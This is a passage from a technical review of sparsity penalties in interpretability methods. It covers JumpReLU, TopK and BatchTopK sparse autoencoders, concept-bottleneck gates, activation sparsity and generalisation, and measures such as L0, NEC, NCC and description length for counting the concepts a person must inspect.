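With shared weights, the gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler rule called JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a positive threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own threshold. Suppose an encoder computes about 3 when a concept is present and anything between −0.4 and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU keeps the small positive values, so the concept is active on some inputs where it is absent. Lowering all the values by 0.5 before applying ReLU removes these false activations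 but also reduces the 3 to 2.5, whereas a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes them without changing the 3.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use JumpReLU to penalise the number of active concepts directly. For a concept perpendicular to the others, with the error halved as before, dropping an activation a adds ½a² to the loss and keeping it adds λ, so keeping it gives a lower loss when a is above √(2λ). With λ = 0.32 the threshold is 0.8, so the activations of 3 and 1 in the table keep their full values and the other two become zero.

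The count of active concepts still has no slope with respect to a threshold on any single input, but its average over many inputs does. Raising a threshold slightly switches off the few activations that were just above it. Each one switched off lowers the penalty by λ and makes the reconstruction a little worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this balance from values in a narrow window around the threshold, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The threshold rises if removing borderline activations would add less than λ each to the reconstruction error, and falls if it would add more. The count penalty affects only the thresholds, and all the other parameters learn from reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not shrink the activations that remain.

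In tests on the language model Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design and at least as well as TopK at the same L0. JumpReLU had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than the gated design did, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

### Setting the number directly

With JumpReLU, researchers still have to find the λ that gives the L0 they want, or add a target for L0. TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero, as the last column of the table above shows for k = 2. It needs no sparsity penalty in the loss and so avoids shrinkage, which is why *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used it to study reasoning models. TopK also reduced storage in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which had to store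 only k activations for each point in the model instead of activations for the whole dictionary.

A fixed k keeps the same number of latents active for an image of a blank wall as for one of a busy street. BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, fixes only the average number per input. In a batch of B inputs, it keeps the kB largest activations wherever they occur. Suppose k is 2 and the batch holds two inputs, one with activations 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other with 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 0.1. The four largest are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so one concept stays active for the first input and three for the second. If this rule were still used after training, an input's description would depend on the other inputs in its batch, so *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* switches to a fixed threshold estimated from the training data.

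Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU on how much the reconstruction harms the language model's predictions.

TopK can also leave latents dead, because a latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adds an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. This loss typically has a weight of only 1/32, yet almost no dead latents remained by the end of training.

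AuxK works less well when k is small. In the weather study, sparser autoencoders took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Most of these still activated, but too rarely to count as alive in its test.

### Gates for named concepts

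Panousis and Marcos give each concept in a bottleneck model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the concept's contribution to the answer. The model computes a score φ for each gate from the image, so different images can use different concepts. Panousis and Marcos compare three ways of making the gates sparse.

The simplest gate passes φ through a sigmoid and applies an l1 penalty to the result. This makes gate values small but never zero. The penalty also has less effect as a gate value shrinks. At a value of 0.001, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.001, so changing φ hardly changes the penalty. Switching concepts off therefore requires a threshold. Panousis and Marcos set gates above it to 1 and the others to 0, then retrain the output weights. Setting the remaining gates to 1 also undoes the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

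The hard-concrete gate can reach zero during training, and its penalty is close in spirit to the count:

1. Add random noise to φ, divide by a temperature of 0.1, and apply a sigmoid. The low temperature pushes most results close to 0 or 1.
2. Stretch the result from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Any sigmoid output below about 0.083 therefore becomes exactly zero. The noise makes each gate open on some training passes and closed on others, with a probability that changes smoothly with φ. With these settings, the probability that a gate is open is sigmoid(φ + 0.24). The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities. JumpReLU is similar in that it also uses the slope of an average, because the count itself has none.

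A Bernoulli gate is a weighted coin toss that comes up 1 with probability sigmoid(φ). Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this probability is from a prior value. Panousis and Marcos set the prior at one in 10,000. The penalty is then about 9.2 for a gate that is certain to be open, 3.9 for one with an even chance of being open, and only 0.04 for one with a 1% chance. Coin tosses have no gradient either, so training replaces them with smooth random values close to 0 or 1.

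After training, Panousis and Marcos drop the noise and apply a threshold to all three kinds of gate. The three reached similar classification accuracy at similar levels of sparsity, so the choice between them has to depend on which concepts each one activates.

### Current practice, and a new use for l1

In recent sparse autoencoders, l1 is mostly a point of comparison. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes TopK as a more direct constraint than l1. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* still trains l1 autoencoders, but alongside JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a version of BatchTopK with nested dictionaries, and for these three it sets the number of active latents to 80 or 160. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active latents for the Qwen3 language models. Outside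 sparse autoencoders, l1 is still used regularly, for example in the language-model adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, bring it back into TopK autoencoders. TopK gives the activations it discards no training signal, so a latent can respond quite strongly to images that have nothing to do with its main concept, and sometimes enter the top k on them. Jacquier and colleagues test two penalties on the activations before the selection:

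- **An l1 penalty on unselected latents.** It lowers only the activations that TopK is about to discard, so the selected ones should not shrink.
- **The ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm.** The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, which closes the scale loophole. The squared ratio acts as an effective number of active concepts. It is k for k equal activations, and about 2.1 for the activations 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2.

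Both penalties skip latents that TopK did not select for any image in the current batch. Otherwise, these latents would be penalised without receiving any reconstruction signal, and they would tend to die. In one setting, the exception reduced the number of dead latents from 2,514 to 40, out of 8,192.

The experiments covered three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a ViT trained on labelled images), two image collections (ImageNet and Open Images) and k of 32, 64 and 128, with three training runs for each combination. The main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The table gives the mean score at k = 32.

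| Vision model and images | TopK alone | With l1 on unselected latents | With l1/l2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| Supervised ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |

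The l1 penalty on unselected latents raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of model, images and k, and left reconstruction essentially unchanged. For the supervised ViT on ImageNet at k = 32, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474, while the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed went from 0.776 to 0.780. The gain for SigLIP2 on the same images was only 0.008. The ratio penalty usually helped less and slightly lowered the mean score in two of the SigLIP2 settings.

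The ratio penalty had other advantages. A TopK autoencoder reconstructs worse if k is changed after training, even to a larger number. Both penalties prevented this damage when k was raised, but only the ratio penalty reduced it when k was lowered. The ratio penalty also concentrated the information needed to classify an image in fewer latents, although accuracy with all the latents was about the same. But it tended to increase the number of dead latents, while the l1 penalty on unselected latents tended to reduce it.

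Jacquier and colleagues also tried an l1 penalty on all latents, selected and unselected. As λ grew, reconstruction worsened much faster and monosemanticity peaked at a lower level. This fits the account of shrinkage above, since the full penalty also lowers the activations used for reconstruction.

The monosemanticity score is computed automatically, and Jacquier and colleagues ran no tests with people. The score measures similarity using the same vision model whose embeddings the autoencoder reconstructs, so a latent can score well on images that have similar embeddings but share no concept a person would recognise. The researchers also chose λ to maximise this score on separate validation images.

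Class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, is a more independent check because λ was chosen without the class labels. For the supervised ViT at k = 32, the l1 penalty on unselected latents raised class purity from 24% to 38%. However, class purity is higher for concepts that match a single class, so a latent for "feathers" would score poorly because many species of bird have them. Neither penalty reduces the number of latents a person must read, since TopK still keeps 32 for every image.

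## Penalising activations to do better on new data

Researchers also penalise activations in networks they don't intend to interpret. The units in these networks are ordinary neurons, not named concepts, and the penalty is meant to lower test error, the error on inputs outside the training data. A large network can overfit by learning quirks of its training set, such as a mislabelled image, that don't recur in new data. Keeping fewer neurons active on each input might reduce this overfitting.

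Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) ran an early test in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They trained 200 ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with l1 activation penalties ranging from 0 to 0.01. The error did not rise until around 85% of the activations were zero. They had warned that too much sparsity reduces what a network of a given size can represent.

Networks with 70% zeros did about as well as networks with almost 85%, which shows that the networks tolerated sparsity but not that sparsity helped. The evidence for a benefit is less direct. On a task of predicting star ratings from restaurant reviews, a ReLU network with 54% zeros had a typical error of 0.746 stars, against 0.774 for a network with a smooth activation function and no zeros. But the networks differed in both the shape of the activation function and the number of zeros, so the comparison doesn't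 show which difference mattered.

There are three separate reasons why sparsity might lower test error, and they don't all concern activations.

### Acting like a smaller network

A million weights connect two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons. If only 50 neurons in each layer are active on some input, only 2,500 of those weights affect the answer. Small networks usually have less room to overfit, but this network is small only for a given input, because another input activates a different 50 neurons.

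Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, deal with this by looking at how firmly the inactive neurons are off. A neuron whose value before the ReLU is far below zero stays inactive when the weights change a little. A neuron just below zero may not. They prove that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, the test error of a ReLU classifier is at most the sum of three terms:

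- the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, or gets right by too narrow a margin
- the share of training examples on which some layer has too few firmly inactive neurons, multiplied by twice the number of hidden layers
- a term that grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference set of weights, chosen independently of those examples, and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

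Sparsity reduces the last term through a quantity called the effective width. If two neighbouring layers have d and d′ neurons, and a and a′ remain after removing the firmly inactive ones, their effective width is (a ln d + a′ ln d′)/2. The theorem uses the largest value in the network, and the last term is roughly proportional to the square root of that value.

For two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, making 950 firmly inactive in each lowers the effective width from about 6,900 to 345. With MNIST images, the last term shrinks only by a factor of about 1.6, because the theorem also counts the input as a layer and treats it as dense by default. Each image has 784 pixels, which gives the input and the first hidden layer an effective width of about 2,800. If only the two hidden layers counted and nothing else changed, the term would shrink by a factor of about 4.5.

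Counting more neurons as inactive lowers the effective width, but some of them will be only just below zero, so more training examples fail the firmness condition.

An l1 penalty provides only part of what the theorem requires. It lowers positive activations, but on any one input it stops acting on a neuron once the neuron switches off. It therefore doesn't push the neuron's pre-activation further below zero, where the neuron would be firmly inactive.

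In Muthukumar and Sulam's tests on MNIST, the bound on the error rate was often above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound fell below 1 for a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons when they used reference weights from a network trained on 5% of the data. With reference weights of zero, it was close to 1. They trained without an activation penalty, so the sparsity arose without one. The theorem gives a reason to expect sparse networks to do well, but lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the error, and the tests don't show that penalising activations lowers either.

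### Few concepts for each task

If a task depends on only five of a hundred available concepts, a method that looks for a predictor with few nonzero weights should need fewer examples, because it has fewer ways to fit noise. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) analyse this case in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. The sparsity here is in the task weights, like the "duck" row in the earlier table of birds. The concept activations can all be nonzero on every input, and Lachapelle and colleagues describe their representation as dense.

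Sparse weights help only if the units match the concepts. If the answer depends on wing colour alone, and one unit stands for wing colour and another for beak shape, the right weights are 1 and 0. If each unit instead mixes the two concepts equally, as on the turned axes described earlier, the right weights are about 0.71 and 0.71, and neither unit can be dropped. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that without a sparsity limit, the best-fitting predictor gives the same answers on both representations. A limit reduces overfitting on both, but a predictor using the mixed representation may no longer be able to give the right answer.

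They checked this in simulated regressions, using the lasso and ridge regression on both separated and mixed concepts. The lasso on separated concepts did best when 5% of the concepts mattered and examples were very scarce. With many examples, all four combinations performed about equally well.

Conversely, sparse tasks can reveal the concepts. Suppose a learner sees infinitely many tasks that share one set of concepts. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if a representation fits every task perfectly, and no task needs more units than it has relevant concepts, then the units must be the true concepts, apart from order and scale. The concepts may be correlated, but the tasks must vary enough that, for each concept, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. If every task that uses beak shape also uses wing colour, this condition fails, and the units may mix the two.

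On 3D Shapes, a set of artificial images with known factors of variation, the method recovered the factors at some penalty strengths even when they were strongly correlated. A comparison method that assumes independent factors did much worse on the correlated data. On miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning new classes from a few photographs, accuracy was unchanged at around 30% sparsity in the task weights and fell at higher sparsity.

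None of this directly supports a penalty on activations. When a model has only one task, penalties on activations and on task weights overlap, since a concept that doesn't help with the task should end up with zero activation everywhere. When many tasks share the concepts, the two penalties can conflict. A concept that matters for one rare task improves the average fit very little, so an activation penalty may remove it, whereas a penalty on task weights can leave it available for that task.

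### Removing weak activations

An l1 penalty sets weak activations to zero, which improves predictions if those activations are mostly noise. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 10 should have an activation of 3 and the rest should be zero, and each measured activation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The layer's expected squared error is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. A soft threshold of 0.6 removes nearly all the noise from the 990 units that should be zero and lowers each of the other ten by 0.6, which reduces the expected squared error to about 4.

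A threshold of 2 brings the error back to about 40, almost all of it now due to shrinkage. If the 990 weak activations had carried useful information, deleting them would have added error instead of removing it. The best λ therefore depends on how much noise there is and on whether the weak activations carry useful information.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, provide some evidence for this account, although they used TopK instead of an l1 penalty. They trained transformers with TopK in each feed-forward layer, where most of a model's neurons are. With a reasonable k, the models performed as well as ordinary ones. They were also less sensitive to wrong training labels and corrupted inputs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Noise suppression would have roughly these effects, with little change on clean data and a gain on noisy data. But the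 resistance to wrong labels could also come from the smaller-network effect, because a network with fewer active neurons may be less able to memorise them.

### Sparsity without a penalty

Large models often become sparse without a penalty. A ReLU network starts with about half its activations at zero, because random weights produce negative values about half the time. Li and colleagues found that by the end of training, on average only 3.0% of feed-forward activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier. In the T5 layer they examined neuron by neuron, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than a tenth of the time, but every neuron was active on some tokens, so dead neurons did not cause the sparsity.

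They then tested whether the sparsity comes from structure in the data. When they trained the image classifier on entirely random labels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Sparsity also appeared when they replaced the photographs with random images. They suggest that it comes from the training process itself, since early gradient steps tend to lower activations. Sparsity therefore doesn't show that a network has learned structure in the data, because these networks became sparse when the data had little or none.

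Recent models that keep exact zeros behave similarly. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that squares the output of its ReLU. In a much smaller model with the same activation function, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

Most current language models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues measured how many activations these models can do without once trained. They set the smallest activations in each feed-forward layer to zero and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the original performance. Larger models tended to tolerate losing more activations, but the share varied by task. For LLaDA-8B, a language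 model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, it ranged from about 51% on one benchmark to 83% on another.

If the weak activations were mainly noise, removing them should often have improved the results. Szatkowski and colleagues saw a modest improvement for one reasoning model on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The same model's score on a test of general knowledge fell more sharply, partly because its answers grew longer and hit a length limit. Weak activations usually seem dispensable, but removing them brings no clear gain in accuracy.

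Adding a penalty can make activations much sparser. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with ReLU and a mild l1 penalty on the feed-forward activations. More than 99% of the activations became zero, with a negligible effect on performance, so the 85% at which error began to rise in 2011 is not a general limit. But Cetin and colleagues used sparsity to make the models faster, not more accurate. Skipping the zeros made models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train.

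Results on unfamiliar inputs complicate the case for sparsity. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the last hidden state, the vector from which a language model predicts its next token. They measured sparsity as concentration, for example the share of the vector's squared length in its largest 10% of entries. The vectors became more concentrated as mathematics problems got harder, as multiple-choice questions gained more wrong options, as texts got longer, and when a passage contradicted what the model had learned. The trend is clear across datasets but noisy for individual questions.

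Jin and colleagues also trained a small transformer on artificial facts. As it learned them, its representations first became more concentrated and then spread out again, while those for less familiar inputs stayed comparatively concentrated. A sparse response can therefore mean that the model is processing an input poorly, so a sparser response is poor evidence that the model will handle that input well. This does not show that a penalty would harm performance on unfamiliar inputs, because the study compared different inputs to the same models and did not train models with different penalties.

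### The best λ for accuracy and the best λ for reading

Researchers can choose λ by measuring error on held-out data, as Tibshirani did for the lasso. That value may not be the best one for a person who wants to inspect the active units.

Test error may barely change over a wide range of λ. In the 2011 experiment, networks with 70% and almost 85% zeros were about equally accurate. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, those percentages would leave 300 and about 150 active neurons, a big difference for someone who has to inspect them. One could choose the strongest penalty that leaves the error unchanged. Percentages can also mislead, since Li and colleagues found that wider layers have a smaller share of active neurons but a larger number of them.

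A shorter list doesn't help much if the units on it have no nameable meaning, and test error can't show whether they do because it depends only on the model's answers. For example, Lachapelle and colleagues prove that unpenalised predictors give the same answers on separated and mixed concepts, so the two representations have the same test error. For the same reason, they say that fit on held-out data cannot be used to choose λ when the goal is to separate the concepts.

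The best λ for reading could be higher or lower than the best λ for accuracy on new data. If a network gains a little accuracy from dozens of weak cues, a reader may prefer a stronger penalty that removes them. But if webbed feet and a flat bill identify ducks equally well, a penalty strong enough to remove one may leave accuracy unchanged, even though a person checking the answer would want to see both. A model can also be accurate while activating concepts that are absent from the image, as in the earlier example of the hooked beak.

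A direct comparison would require training the same model with many values of λ and recording both its test error and how well people understand its units. Glorot and colleagues varied λ but recorded only sparsity and error. The 3D Shapes experiment by Lachapelle and colleagues comes closer, because they knew the true factors and could measure how well each learned unit matched one. Except at very large λ, a linear predictor could still recover the true factors from all the units together, but how well individual units matched the factors depended on λ. So λ can change what the units mean while leaving the information for prediction almost intact. However, matching known factors is only a stand-in for how well people understand the units, and the experiment penalised the task weights rather than the activations.

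## Counting the concepts a person must inspect

The number of concepts a person must inspect depends on what they want to check. To check one answer, they need to inspect the concepts that contributed to it. To check how a model recognises ducks in general, they need to inspect every concept that can count for or against "duck". To check the whole model, they need to inspect all its concepts. The invented bird model from the first section has six concepts, of which an average of 2.25 are active on a photograph and five have nonzero weights for "duck".

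### Weak activations

L0 counts an activation of 0.2 the same as an activation of 3. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* that noise and rounding often leave many tiny values, which inflate the count but contribute almost nothing. An effective number gives weak values less weight. One example is the squared l1/l2 ratio described earlier, which *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) calls numerical sparsity. For the activations 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, this ratio is 4.6²/10.2, or about 2.1, while L0 is 4.

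The squared ratio belongs to a family of measures that *Sparse Recovery* (2024) also describes. Each measure treats an activation's share of the total as a probability and exponentiates an entropy computed from these shares. The version based on Shannon entropy gives 2.6 for the same four activations. He et al. prove that this version equals L0 multiplied by a factor that is 1 when all the nonzero activations are equal and smaller otherwise (about 0.65 here).

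The choice of version matters most when the input has a long tail of small activations. If the same input also has 100 activations of 0.01, L0 rises to 104. The squared ratio rises only to 3.1, but the Shannon version rises to 8.0, because the tail now holds 18% of the total activation. Two papers that report an "effective number" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

A strong activation can also be irrelevant to the answer. For photo 4 in the bird example, "feathers" has the highest activation, 0.7, but its weight for "duck" is zero. "White belly" has the lowest nonzero activation, 0.3, but contributes the most to "duck". A person who read only the two strongest activations would miss "white belly".

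Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues apply the Shannon version to a whole layer in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). They add up each latent's activations over a dataset and compute the effective number from the totals. In the bird model, "feathers" accounts for half of all activation, and the six concepts have an effective number of about 4.3. Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as how many neurons the layer would need to store its concepts without interference. It is less suitable for counting the concepts an auditor must read, because a concept that is active on one input in a million hardly changes it, even if that concept is important when it appears.

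### Weights for each class

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) counts output weights instead of activations. Its Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class, averaged over all classes. "Duck" has five such concepts. If the bird model had one other class, with three nonzero weights, its NEC would be 4. Despite the name, NEC doesn't discount small weights, so a concept with a weight of 0.01 counts in full.

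Srivastava and colleagues introduced NEC partly because bottleneck models with enough random concepts can be accurate. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which they chose so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They gradually relax the penalty on the output weights until NEC is close to 5, then delete the smallest weights to make it exactly 5.

It would be easier to train a model without this limit and show people only the top five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on bird photographs by keeping the five largest weights for each class and deleting the rest. For three earlier methods with no limit on NEC, this changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the models' predictions. For their own model it changed only 0.12%, but that model already had an average of five weights per class, so there was little to delete. The other three results show that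 the five largest weights can be a poor guide to what a model does when it was trained without the limit. A list of the five largest contributions on each photograph might be a better guide, because it would take the activations into account.

### Contributions to one decision

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replace NEC with a count of this kind, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For one image and one class:

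1. Multiply each concept's value by its weight for the class and drop the sign. This is the concept's contribution.
2. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Count how many it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, which De Santis and colleagues set at 95%.

NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes, though one can also compute it for the predicted class alone. The table shows steps 1 to 3 for "duck" in the bird model.

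| | Active concepts (L0) | Effective number | Concepts covering 95% of the contribution to "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Photo 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Photo 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Photo 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.2 | 1.25 |

The values in the last column are much lower than five, the number of concepts that count towards NEC, because most of those five are inactive on any given photograph. In their own models, De Santis and colleagues standardise the concept values, so an absent concept usually has a negative value instead of zero and can contribute as "NOT red shoulders", for example. Almost no values are exactly zero, so NCC at 100% coverage equals NEC.

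They replaced NEC because it limits the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 nonzero weights in total, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. A varied class may need more than that, even if each image needs only a few. Their example is the ImageNet class "pineapple", which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field.

The difference was largest on a dataset with seven kinds of skin lesion. At an NEC of 5 the model used 29 concepts and was 69.4% accurate, while at an NCC of 5 it used 47 concepts and was 72.8% accurate. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 72.2%. Some of the gain may come from NCC being a looser limit, since it ignores the last 5% of contributions. The larger vocabulary also makes the whole model more work to check. The ImageNet model uses about five concepts per decision but 2,572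 altogether.

NCC also counts "NOT" concepts the same as any others. De Santis and colleagues show an explanation from a competing model in which four of the five main reasons for identifying a great grey shrike are absences, including "NOT large black spider", so a person learns little about the bird even though the list is short.

### The dictionary behind the list

The counts so far don't account for the size of the dictionary, but a list of the same length takes more information to specify when it comes from a larger dictionary. The bird dataset that De Santis and colleagues use has 312 human-labelled attributes. There are about 10¹² ways to choose 6 of them, so naming which 6 are present takes about 40 bits, or 40 yes-or-no answers. Naming which 20 of 16,384 latents are active takes about 219 bits, both because the list is longer and because each concept takes about 11 bits instead of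 7. L0 is therefore more informative when reported with the dictionary's size. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports both, with about 32, 64 or 128 active latents and dictionaries 4, 8 or 16 times as wide as the layer.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description at a given accuracy. The description length is the number of bits needed to send an input's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. With a dictionary of D latents and B bits for the strength of each active one, it is at most roughly

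L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A lower L0 shortens the description, but keeping the same accuracy usually requires a larger D, which lengthens it. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways to describe the activations of the language model GPT-2, using 7 bits for each strength:

- **A typical sparse autoencoder.** With 65 active latents out of 25,000, the description takes 1,405 bits per token.
- **The raw activations.** All 768 numbers take 5,376 bits.
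- **One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens.** L0 is 1, but log₂ D is about 1,999. The paper gives a length of 13,993 bits, although its formula gives only about 2,006.

Even with the corrected figure, the description with a single active latent is longer than the one with 65. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two capture all of it.

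They also trained autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones, with many active latents, learned small fragments of digits. The widest, with few active latents, learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes seem the most useful parts for a reader, but this is the researchers' own judgement, and they didn't ask other people to rate the latents.

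The dictionary with the lower average L0 can have the longer description, even with only two concepts. Suppose A and B each occur on 20% of inputs, independently. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent dictionary has a lower average L0, 0.36 against 0.40, because two of its latents are never active at once, but its description is longer, at 1.51 bits against 1.44. If A and B occurred together on 18% of inputs, the three-latent dictionary would have both the lower L0 and the shorter description, at 0.96 bits. An l1 penalty doesn't account for description length.

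Description length still understates the effort a large dictionary demands of a person. Doubling the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents adds only about 20 bits to a list of 20 latents, but it adds 16,384 meanings that the reader may have to learn. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their full definition and then ignore it, because its size is fixed and becomes negligible over a large dataset. This is reasonable for a computer that stores the dictionary once. A person who checks ten decisions with 20 active latents each may have to learn up to 200 meanings, and that effort is spread over only ten decisions.

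### What a shorter list leaves out

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and lists parsimony, coverage and fidelity as separate qualities. These can conflict, because shortening a list usually means leaving something out.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) derives an exact tradeoff between L0 and reconstruction error for a simplified case. Concepts are either present or absent, their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and each latent represents exactly one concept. The average L0 plus the average squared error then equals the average number of concepts present. For example, if three concepts are present on average and two latents are active on average, the average squared error is 1. Removing a concept from the dictionary raises the average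 error by the fraction of inputs in which that concept is present.

Mixing concepts in one latent can lower L0 without adding error. If two concepts always occur together, a single latent for both gives an L0 of 1 and no error, whereas separate latents need an L0 of 2. Mencattini and colleagues prove that when the most accurate dictionary at a given L0 mixes concepts, any unmixed dictionary that is at least as accurate must have more active latents. A list can therefore be short and accurate because its items mix concepts, which makes them harder to interpret, and neither L0 nor description length measures this difficulty.

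In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) measured how much of a real model's output a short list of concepts can reproduce. For every class, they multiply each concept's activation by its importance for that class, add up the results and compare the total with the model's own score. The sum is deliberately simple because a person reading the list has to connect the concepts to the answer in the same way.

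One study tested seven methods for finding concepts in trained image models, using five concepts per class. For a model that sorted photographs into 101 kinds of object, it measured the gap between the model's probabilities and those computed from the concepts, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. A TopK autoencoder had the smallest gap, 0.195, while the other methods ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Despite this gap, the autoencoder's concepts gave the same top answer as the model on 99.2% of photographs. Its five concepts per class were therefore usually enough to predict the model's top answer, but not the model's confidence in that answer or how it ranked the alternatives.

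Kumar and Ahuja then increased the number of concepts. One might expect this to bring the list steadily closer to the model, but it often didn't:

- Four methods barely improved or became worse on at least one of the two error measures.
- The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated.
- Only two related methods, MCD and HU-MCD, improved throughout, and their gains soon levelled off.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest stopping where the gains level off. This rule is sensible for MCD and HU-MCD, but a "concept" in these methods is a subspace that can have several dimensions, so five of their concepts may be harder to understand than five latents. The other methods fail to improve partly because most of them learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. Those concepts can badly misrepresent images of other classes, however many concepts are used. The tests cover only a model's final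 layer, and they measure faithfulness, not whether people understood the concepts.

Some methods make their accounts complete by adding a residual for whatever the concepts miss. Kumar and Ahuja note that this residual has no interpretation and cannot be part of the explanation a user sees. Explanations from bottleneck models often end with a similar remainder. De Santis and colleagues show an explanation for the class "bridegroom" in which five concepts contribute 9.48 and the other 2,643 together contribute 0.26. The 0.26 is a net figure, so it could include large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. NCC avoids this problem by ignoring signs.

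Concepts left off the list can also decide a close case, even if their total contribution is small. Suppose the contributions to the winning class are all positive and add up to 10, and the list covers at least 95% of that total. The omitted concepts then contribute up to 0.5. If the runner-up is only 0.3 behind, the omitted concepts may be the reason it lost, and a person reading the list would not know.

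Even a list that covered 100% of the contributions would explain only the last step, from concepts to answer. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier step, from the image to the concept values, remains a black box. Their list for the great grey shrike begins with "black mask across eyes", but a person reading it can't tell whether the model detected the mask or something else that usually appears in the same photographs.

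## Penalties in models with named concepts

A sparsity penalty in a concept bottleneck model can drop a concept for a whole class, if it acts on the output weights, or for only one image, if it acts on the concept activations and the gates that multiply them.

### Few concepts per class, thousands per image

Label-free models penalise the weights, as do post-hoc models, which are bottleneck models built from trained networks. The usual penalty is the elastic net, which combines the l1 norm of the weights with the sum of their squares.

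Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted how many concepts such models use on a single image. They call a concept active if its value and its weight for at least one class are both nonzero. The last four rows of the table are versions of their own model, with and without a gate on the activations.

| Model | Active per ImageNet image | ImageNet accuracy | Share active per bird photo | Bird accuracy |
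|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 4,238 of 4,521 | 78.1% | 99.95% | 74.4% |
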